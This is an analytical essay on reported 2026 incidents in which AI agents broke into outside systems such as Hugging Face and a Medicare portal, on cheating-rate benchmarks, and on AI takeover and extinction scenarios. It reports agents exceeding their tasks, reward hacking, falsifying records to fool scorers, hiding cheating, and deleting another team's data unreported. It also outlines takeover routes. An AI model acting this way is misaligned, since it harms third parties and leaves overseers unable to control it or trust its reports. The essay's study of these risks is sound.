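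Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face breach and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to DT Next's *Loss of control*. Transformer reports that Irregular, the firm running those tests, had given the models internet access by mistake.

All of these agents had hacking tasks, so a sceptic could say that they did roughly what people asked, only in the wrong place. That is harder to say about the OpenAI agent that breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, quotes the New York Times as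 reporting that the systems had "relatively mundane data collection" to do. They turned to hacking techniques when they had trouble getting data from websites.

### The objection to "rogue"

Many writers accept these facts and still deny that any AI "went rogue". The most careful version of the objection, in Social Europe, defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals". Its test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. On this view, OpenAI's agents lacked agency because they broke out to finish an absurd assignment, rather than questioning it or breaking out to be free.

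People also carry out absurd or harmful orders. But according to the article, they have to overcome something to do so, such as their judgement or discomfort, which is why we hold them responsible for what they do under orders. On this view, the agents had nothing to overcome.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others, and a minority refused to join the attack, calling it unethical. Both facts seem to suggest that the agents had intentions. Social Europe replies that OpenAI had trained these models to coordinate with each other. It attributes the refusals to random variation, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. It doesn't present any of this as reassuring, and describes the breach as "sophisticated instrumental systems running out of control".

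Other critics are more concerned about who gets blamed. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Higgins says that the word implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, while OpenAI apparently hadn't forbidden its agents to hack outside servers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a law scholar similarly argues that people shouldn't be surprised when software tries everything if nobody has specified what it may not do.

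The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also concluded that the July breach was mainly a human failure. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a summary by a conservative outlet, says that engineers saw a model exploiting a weakness and let it continue. The summary is unclear about the dates. In OpenAI's own report, the decision that fits this description was made on 27 June and concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The company says nobody there knew about the July attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The June decision was still a serious mistake, because stopping to investigate might have prevented the July attack.

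Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, argues that when companies describe a model as an independent actor, the machine takes the blame for decisions that people made in designing it. Lawmakers then write rules for the product and overlook the company. But he also rejects the opposite extreme, writing that a machine whose text runs code has acted in the world "whether it has intent or not".

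### Harm without a mind

*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) compares the July breach to the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. He meant only to measure the size of the network, according to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), but a bug made it spread far too fast. Within a day it had reached some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and many failed under the load. Some institutions had to disconnect themselves for days, even though the worm had no mind and Morris meant no damage.

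The Morris worm shows that software without intentions can be a threat. But people who object to the word "rogue" can still say that Morris wrote a bad program and was responsible for it.

OpenAI's agents are different because no engineer wrote the methods they used. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour even though they don't fully control it. Nobody programmed the agents to break into Hugging Face. They did it because training had made them persistent in pursuing objectives. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but says that people who stop there are missing the point. In the same sense, an employee who robs a bank after being told "get me some cash" is following an instruction.

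Higgins's simple remedy is to tell the agents not to hack. The evidence that this would work is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Transformer adds that the models in AISI's tests had been through training that was supposed to prevent such conduct. Under Anthropic's written principles, for instance, Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with. But a general principle from training may have less effect than a clear prohibition in the prompt, and AISI's agents had no such prohibition. Adding an explicit rule would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented some of these incidents.

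### Where the agents' goals came from

Social Europe is right that the agents didn't seek freedom for its own sake, but its claim that they only served goals people had given them is less convincing. OpenAI had asked them to exploit particular vulnerabilities. They worked instead for a passing score, and some gave up even that to help other agents, though no one had assigned either goal.

These goals most likely came from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior a checker accepts. OpenAI discusses the breach as a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers didn't intend. The research prototype was also in training while agents were using an earlier message board, which they had started in May. OpenAI shut that board down before the July test, and the agents built a new one.

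People get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing, and we still call those goals theirs. Anyone who argues that a model's goals aren't its own because they came from training has to explain why training is different.

The article's other criterion, the ability to refuse for a reason, is more useful because researchers could test it. If refusals were random, they would be about equally common whatever the agents were joining. If refusals became more common as the likely harm increased, they would look more like a response to reasons. Investigators have so far reported that most agents joined and a few refused, which fits either explanation.

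### Three meanings of "intention"

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "intention" has at least three meanings, and the evidence is different for each.

The first is conscious purpose, which means being aware of wanting a result. The records from July can't show whether the agents had this. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board, but a model trained on human writing could produce that phrase whether or not it felt anything. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* says that AI lacks a mind, though it also calls the breach "extremely bad". The claim about minds may be right, but the break-in isn't evidence for or against it.

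The second meaning is choosing means to reach a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "the intentional stance" for treating something as having beliefs and goals because this helps us predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program does this by assuming that it wants to win. Salvaggio recommends also using the design stance, which predicts a system's behaviour from what its makers built it to do.

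The agents' biggest mistake, expecting their records to be checked, is good evidence for this kind of intention. They spent days trying to falsify those records, though nothing in ExploitGym checked them. A person could easily have predicted this from the agents' false belief, but not from knowing only how the test worked.

(The word "belief" needn't mean anything mysterious here. The agents write out reasoning before they act, and investigators compared that text with what the agents did next.)

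When one route into Hugging Face failed, the agents tried another. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked only for a simulation, and that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One would expect this behavior from a search for information, but not from vandalism or randomly chosen commands.

Investigators who read the transcripts found agents discussing plainly how to make improper flags look legitimate, and at least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a human. These findings contradict Forlini's earlier suggestion, made in July, that the models may not even have regarded their work as cheating.

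This second kind of intention requires so little that even a thermostat can be said to "want" the room at 20 degrees. Attributing goals and expectations to hundreds of agents explains days of their varied activity, whereas attributing a want to the thermostat adds nothing to what we know from its wiring.

The third meaning is legal intent. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and the defendant has to be a person or an organisation. DT Next quotes Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, calling the breach "GPT's first felony". That is legally inaccurate, because a program can't commit a felony. Transformer more carefully says that some of the incidents would probably be federal crimes if a human had done the same things.

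So a prosecutor would have to look at the people involved. In 1991 an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had meant to get into computers without permission, even though he hadn't meant to damage them. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face, so there may be no one to convict for a break-in that would be a crime if a person did it. The company could still be liable in a civil suit, where carelessness can be enough.

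### Whether it was an "attack"

Under Shirey's glossary, a break-in is an attack only if it is intentional. Whether the July agents attacked Hugging Face therefore depends on what "intentional" means.

| Meaning of "intentional" | Whether the July breach meets it | What the breach is under Shirey's glossary |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were conscious of a purpose | Unknown | Unclear |
| The agents chose means to reach a goal | Yes | An attack |
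| A person or company had the state of mind that a crime requires | No sign of it so far | A "threat action", but not an attack |

The fifth premise is therefore defensible as a claim about what "attack" means. Someone who reserves the word for conscious beings or legal persons can consistently say that OpenAI's agents attacked no one. But this doesn't show that the agents posed no security threat, because they met NIST's definition of a threat whichever row of the table one accepts. Hugging Face's engineers had to clean the same servers and replace the same credentials under any definition of "attack".

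People have also argued about whether "breach" is the right word. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University as saying that getting into several of the accounts on other services "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". Poor security makes accounts easier to get into and gives the owner a share of the responsibility, but the agents still had no permission to enter them.

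### Blame and cause

Writers on both sides often work out who is to blame for a harm and think they have also shown what caused it, or the reverse. A person is to blame if they should have acted differently, whereas a cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened.

The July breach had many causes. OpenAI accidentally set impossible tasks, ran its most capable model without adequate monitoring and let a suspicious run continue in June. Hugging Face users had left their login credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's software had flaws. The agents looked for the credentials, found them and used them. If any one of these causes had been absent, the breach might not have happened, or might have been much smaller.

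Only the people on this list can deserve blame, and OpenAI deserves most of it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, said in Scientific American, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it." But the agents are still among the causes. The Next Web's headline aptly compares the AI to a bear instead of a mastermind. If a zoo leaves a gate open, it is to blame for any harm that follows, but the harm depends a great deal on whether the enclosure holds a bear or a rabbit.

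Stronger sandboxes would be a complete solution if poor containment were the only cause. But if models also differ in how readily they cross boundaries, developers need to change the models too, particularly because most customers want agents that can reach the internet.

Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks none of these incidents involved a rogue AI, and that this is why people should worry. A rebellious machine would at least be an unusual fault, but agents that break into computers while trying to finish ordinary assignments could do so wherever people give them assignments.

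### Measuring how often agents cheat

Researchers can test whether the model itself matters by changing only the model and keeping the situation the same. AISI's 122 runs were a rough version of this test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, over 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, over 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. But most of the 17 came from one agent's sustained activity, so the comparison between models is weak. The 112 runs without unsanctioned actions are more informative. Agents in those runs also had open internet access, so open access alone wasn't enough to cause such actions.

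In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios, built around ordinary tasks, and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

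| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which also reports that Gray Swan funds its own public tests. Over 1,000 tasks like these, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. Since every model faced the same scenarios, differences this large must come from the models rather than the test environment, and so mostly from how their developers trained them. Researchers can thus measure propensity without deciding whether the system has a mind.

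Greater ability also doesn't seem to make cheating unavoidable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July, and that all of them cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the more capable models in those tests weren't more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that training techniques were the cause. In the table, results vary widely even among Google's three models.

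METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades individual incidents in a similar way. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. In 25 of the cases, the agent did both to some degree.

A model with a low rate in Gray Swan's test may still cheat often in some settings. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that scores 0.8% could cheat in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports Gray Swan's view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious settings. That is plausible, but it is riskier to infer from good behavior on ordinary tasks that a model will behave well in serious settings, because it may act differently when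 its task is impossible and it has days to work on it.

The July breach illustrates how much the situation matters. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, if "tens of thousands" is accurate, so the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face were at most about 3.5% of the total. But of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. Those agents weren't typical, since many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and once there they read messages from hundreds of others already taking part. Most of the remaining agents never came across the board, so we can't tell from their record what they would have done if they had.

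## Whether the harm could become a catastrophe

There is no sign that the July breach physically hurt anybody. Someone can accept every harm described so far, from fraud to break-ins, and still hold the weakest version of the claim, which is that language models won't cause a catastrophe.

A catastrophe could mean mass death, which forecasters often define as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. It could also mean a lasting loss of human control, which Paul Christiano calls an AI takeover. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's preferences and now leads the Alignment Research Center, describes a takeover in lectures published in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He says AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would have as little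 effect as one person trying to stop the US military.

Much of the published argument is about human extinction, which is an extreme case of mass death, so a good reason to doubt it may not be a reason to doubt a smaller catastrophe.

### From a breach to a catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe, a system that had broken into a company would still need resources, such as money and computers to run on. To kill people, it would need physical means, such as weapons, machinery or people willing to act for it. It would have to keep running even if one company switched off its computers. Finally, every attempt to stop it would have to fail, including those by governments, security firms and the AI systems that work for them.

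The July agents had very little of this. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. They controlled no machinery, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. But they showed some persistence by building a new message board after OpenAI shut down their first one.

If each of these four further conditions has a 10% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones have been, a breach would lead to a catastrophe one time in 10,000. If each has a 50% chance, it would do so one time in 16. Treating the conditions as unrelated can easily lead us to underestimate these chances, because a system that has secretly kept copies of itself running for a year is probably also good at getting money. There may also be several ways to meet each condition.

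A malicious person could also supply the motive and do the physical work, leaving the model to supply only knowledge. The biology trials suggest that 2025 models helped beginners much more with planning than with laboratory work. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Anyone who claims that there will be no catastrophe has to rule out this possibility too.

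### Yudkowsky's scenario

The best-known account of how an AI might kill everyone is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation he co-founded. He assumes an AGI that is far more capable than people and doesn't care whether they survive. In outline, his scenario goes like this:

| Step | Seen in some form by late 2026? |
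|---|---|
| The system gets access to the internet | Yes. OpenAI's agents did this in July, although OpenAI meant them to work offline |
| It orders custom-made biological molecules from companies that sell them | No known case of a system doing this without people's consent |
| It bribes or tricks a person into combining them | Partly. In AISI's tests, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. No known case involves dangerous physical work |
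| The result is microscopic machinery that builds more advanced machines | No |
| These machines multiply and spread around the world unnoticed | No |
| They kill everyone at about the same time | No |

Internet access is the best-documented step. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, one more than the company first reported, in which Claude models got into outside systems. In all four, someone had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

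People have seen, at least in part, the steps a system can take by sending text, but nobody has seen the physical ones. Yudkowsky says his scenario is a lower bound, meaning that a very intelligent system would find something at least as effective. Proving that his microscopic machines can't exist therefore wouldn't refute him. But treating the scenario as a lower bound also makes his argument hard to check, because the argument then depends mostly on methods that nobody has described.

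The psychologist Steven Pinker has an objection that applies to any such method. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as saying that an intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that AI will eventually surpass people. That is a good answer to doubts about whether AI will keep improving, but it doesn't show how many experiments a more intelligent system could skip.

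Yudkowsky's scenario depends on skipping most of the experiments. He writes that a million failed attempts to build such machines would be too expensive, so the system would have to succeed using what it had learned elsewhere. He points out that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did. But AlphaFold 2 learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so its success only partly supports the idea that a system could do without experiments.

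In one of his lectures, Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member, outlined a less exotic route to catastrophe, in which AI systems might take control of one company, spread across the internet, take over other organisations and recruit people to their side. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports that he expects more powerful systems will be able to manipulate people, create new weapons and commandeer robots.

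The first step has partly happened, because OpenAI's agents took over the computer cluster that ran their own test. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks the July breach unfolded much as a takeover attempt would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. That describes their motives fairly, but the agents also lacked the means to keep what they had taken, and different motives wouldn't have given them those means.

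### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate, not whether it would want to.

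They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and spread out. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The researchers thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

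Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could have them made without anyone stopping it.

The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. the objective of causing extinction
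2. control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

The researchers concluded that the attempt would fail without all four, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer still thinks that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The L.A. Times column on AI and extinction says the researchers thought such threats probably should be ruled out, but Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone.

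Experiments and incidents have shown that AI systems can meet parts of the third requirement. Models can persuade people, and some agents have tried to hide what they did. There is no public case of a system that set out to cause extinction, controlled missiles or chemical plants, or could have kept power stations and computer factories running by itself.

The study is useful on extinction, but it can't support the claim that there will be no catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would fall short of RAND's standard for extinction, and Vermeer calls an AI-launched nuclear war "cataclysmic". An AI could also take over without trying to kill everyone, and people could go on running the power stations under its control.

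Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that RAND considered the events in the wrong order. If humans lost control first, an AI could order some people to make weapons and use them against the rest. The AI wouldn't have to hurry, because nobody could take control back, so RAND's third requirement, hiding for long enough, would matter much less. But the reply assumes the hardest part, which is that an AI could gain and keep such control. RAND's study of three ways to kill people doesn't settle that either.

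### Prophecies and percentages

Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because nobody can test their assumptions. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, similarly thinks the numbers give an illusion of objectivity. He compares them to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which forecast that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and to the computer simulation that later charted such fears.

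An untestable forecast can still be probable. If nobody can test an assumption, there is little basis for giving it any particular probability, whether 50% or one in a million. Yudkowsky offers a reason why the decisive test might never be available. He argues that people can learn a lot from weaker systems that can't kill them, but that they have to get the first sufficiently dangerous system right because they couldn't try again after a fatal mistake.

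AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that concrete evidence may come too late, but still advises governments not to rely on estimates of the risk's probability. People would rightly ask for evidence from anyone who announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, and the same standard applies to forecasts about AI.

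Published estimates vary widely. Those below come from The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) and the economist Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | By 2200 | 30.5% |
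| A study with 89 "superforecasters", people with a good record of prediction | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| The same study | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
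| AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030 | Less than 0.5% |
| The same AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Less than 5% |

The different outcomes and deadlines explain only some of the spread. If Christiano's 15% and the AI forecasters' 0.5% were both right, fewer than one in 30 losses of control would kill a billion people by about 2030. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, so he would probably put the share higher.

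The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the Irish Times that the superforecasters are probably closest, but that forecasts vary this much because "we are clueless". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable" while saying that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

But some of the underlying assumptions are testable. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook also has AI systems forecast smaller disasters, such as one that causes a thousand deaths. Harford notes that people can observe whether these happen and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

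### What reviewers concluded about the models of mid-2026

The most detailed assessment of existing models is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report considers three sources of catastrophe among models up to 15 July: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

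Anthropic bases the rating on several claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. A third is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent milder problems from causing a catastrophe. The company also says it could be wrong, because its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

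In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They agreed mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training had made them safe or safeguards would stop them. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

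The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could have missed problems that Anthropic had missed or left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

Their conclusion supports the sceptics about the models of July 2026 because those models had limited abilities, which is roughly the reason Smith gave about the models of 2023. It doesn't support the claim that language models will always be this limited. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, had similarly found early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would make escape possible. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely models were to escape control later.

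A low rating based on limited ability may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But its reviewers, who had much more access to the company's data, found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

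### Disputes about later systems

In Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He added that he had no quantitative model and that any number he gave would be a subjective opinion. His most quoted remark, that the odds would be like a coin flip, assumed that people would build AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to do that, but he still considers the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

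In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano says that the incidents so far caused "very small-scale harms" but that much more powerful systems with the same faults might cause irreversible ones. His evidence is largely about how quickly AI systems are improving. Infobae reports his example of a test made up of freelance jobs that each take a person about ten hours. AI systems did less than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%.

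The L.A. Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks people should worry about the humans who build and use AI. He gives the example of an American air strike that killed as many as 180 people at a primary school during the Iran war. He says that the military had relied on AI to identify the target, but that humans decided to bomb it. This is a good argument about who is to blame, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the rule that a human must decide didn't prevent the strike.

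Hiltzik also suggests that Anthropic may have warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus partly to show off its product. Big Technology, a technology newsletter, calls the risk impossible to quantify but disagrees that the warning is marketing, because such warnings lead politicians to demand hearings and pauses, which could cost AI companies a lot of money. Neither theory about motives is evidence of whether the warnings are true.

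*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, accepts that AI can be dangerous and that people could use it to design deadly viruses, but points out that AI could also help develop vaccines against them. This is a reason for hope, because a vaccine is one of the responses that would have to fail before an outbreak became a catastrophe. How much it would help depends on whether people could make and distribute it before the virus spread.

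The essay also objects that intelligence is a range of abilities, not a quantity that people can compare between humans and machines. That may be so, but in Christiano's takeover scenario, AI systems would only have to outdo people at hacking, persuasion and a few other things.

It also objects that AI systems won't develop goals independently of human direction. This is too strong a claim about present systems, because the July agents pursued goals that nobody had assigned them. But nothing they did suggests that they wanted to get rid of people. One of the main points on which Christiano and the sceptics disagree is whether further training will produce systems that treat people as obstacles.

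They also disagree about how far AI can improve itself. The essay argues that self-improvement can't keep accelerating because almost every real process eventually reaches a steady state. According to Zvi, METR has so far seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Progress may well level off, but that would prevent a catastrophe only if it happened before AI systems could carry out the physical steps that nobody has yet seen them take.

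## How to judge a claim that future systems cannot do something

In early 2023 nobody had seen a language model break into a company, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did it. So it is only mildly reassuring that nobody has yet seen an AI system cause a physical catastrophe. Some things that have never happened are impossible, though, and the last step in the argument for harmlessness is the claim that dangerous language models are among them, because today's limits come from the technology itself and will apply to every later model.

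### What supports the claim

Some impossibility claims are true by definition, such as Noah Smith's 2023 statement that large language models are not AGI. No experiment can refute it, because he wouldn't have called an AGI a language model. When engineers give a model tools and memory, the statement may stay true, but it no longer covers the system people are using. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why the harm depends on what the system is called.

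A mathematical proof is much stronger support, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. The theorem about what a transformer can compute in a single pass holds unless its proof contains a mistake, but a chatbot makes many passes, so the limit may not apply to it.

Claims based on physical limits are the most likely to stay true when software changes. Light needs about 57 milliseconds each way to travel the 17,000 kilometres between London and Sydney, so no program in London can get a reply from Sydney in less than a tenth of a second, however intelligent it is. RAND's finding that some people would survive the launch of every nuclear warhead rests partly on a physical limit, since the explosions are the same whoever launches them, but it would no longer hold if countries built far more warheads. Physical limits also rule out very little, since crimes such as theft don't require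 exceeding the speed of light.

Yann LeCun claims that text alone won't teach a system to predict the physical world. His claim is about a design, and a single system of that design that made such predictions would refute it. More often, engineers change the design and keep the name. Smith wrote that language models took in only a narrow type of input and couldn't make art. Companies have since trained models on images and sound as well as text, and people still call them language models.

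The weakest support for a claim that future systems cannot do something is that nobody has made a system do it yet. One success refutes the claim, and that success may come from a new model, an extra tool or somebody who tries harder. People often present this kind of evidence as if it showed a limit of the system's design. In 2023, "a language model can't operate a bank account" mostly meant that nobody had connected a model to one. A good way to find out what somebody means is to ask which change to the system would make them withdraw the claim. If they can't think of one, they probably mean that it is impossible by definition.

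### Smith's 2023 essay, statement by statement

Smith's Noahpinion essay is unusually easy to check because he gave specific reasons. The table shows how accurate each of his main statements was when he wrote it and how accurate it is as of December 2026.

| What Smith wrote | Early 2023 | December 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model can't deal with a bank unless engineers build and train it for that | True of the chatbots on sale | False | A payment tool needs only some code and a written description, with no retraining |
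| It does nothing until a human prompts it, and then only produces text | True of the chatbots on sale | False | OpenAI's dots look for useful work when they have no task, and agents run code |
| It can't tell a robot to do things | Doubtful | False | Models such as RT-2 turn written instructions into movements |
| For someone who wants to build weapons, it is like a search engine | Roughly true | False for planning, undecided for laboratory work | Controlled trials with beginners |
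| Early misdeeds would put people on guard | Untested | Undecided | The reaction to the incidents of 2026 |
| It has no plausible way to end humanity | True | Undecided | Nobody has seen the physical steps |

Smith was right that the chatbots of early 2023 couldn't rob a bank. There is still no public case of an agent stealing from a bank on its own initiative, so the entry is wrong only about what agents can be connected to and how much work it takes to connect them.

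His statement about autonomy has held up least well. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A human still assigns the work, and OpenAI stresses that people remain central to its research, but the agent then takes many steps without being told to take each one.

Smith's statement about robots was doubtful even when he made it, because Google researchers had already used a language model in 2022 to choose which of its trained skills a robot should use next. Smith made an exception for robots built "in a very silly way", but robot makers have since deliberately built them in roughly that way.

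The point about early misdeeds is the hardest to judge. Some evidence supports it. OpenAI's records show that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, and that the growth sped up after the company responded to the July breach. But OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious test continue in June, and the company launched dots in September, so people became more exposed during the same months that they became more careful.

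Smith's conclusion still stands in the sense that humanity has survived, but most of the reasons he gave to reassure readers no longer hold.

### What he says he missed

Three years after writing the essay, Smith revisited it in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He still thinks he was probably right about the models of early 2023, and that he would have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", because a chatbot is only one way of using a language model. He says he overlooked that computer code is a language too. A model that can learn English can learn code, and code may be easier because a program either works or doesn't.

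He attributes part of this to technical advances after 2023, above all reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. That is fair, but some of the evidence was already available. GitHub had been selling since 2022 a tool that uses a language model to write code. Smith had asked what a machine that produces paragraphs could do to people, but it would have been more useful to ask what other things, such as code, are also text.

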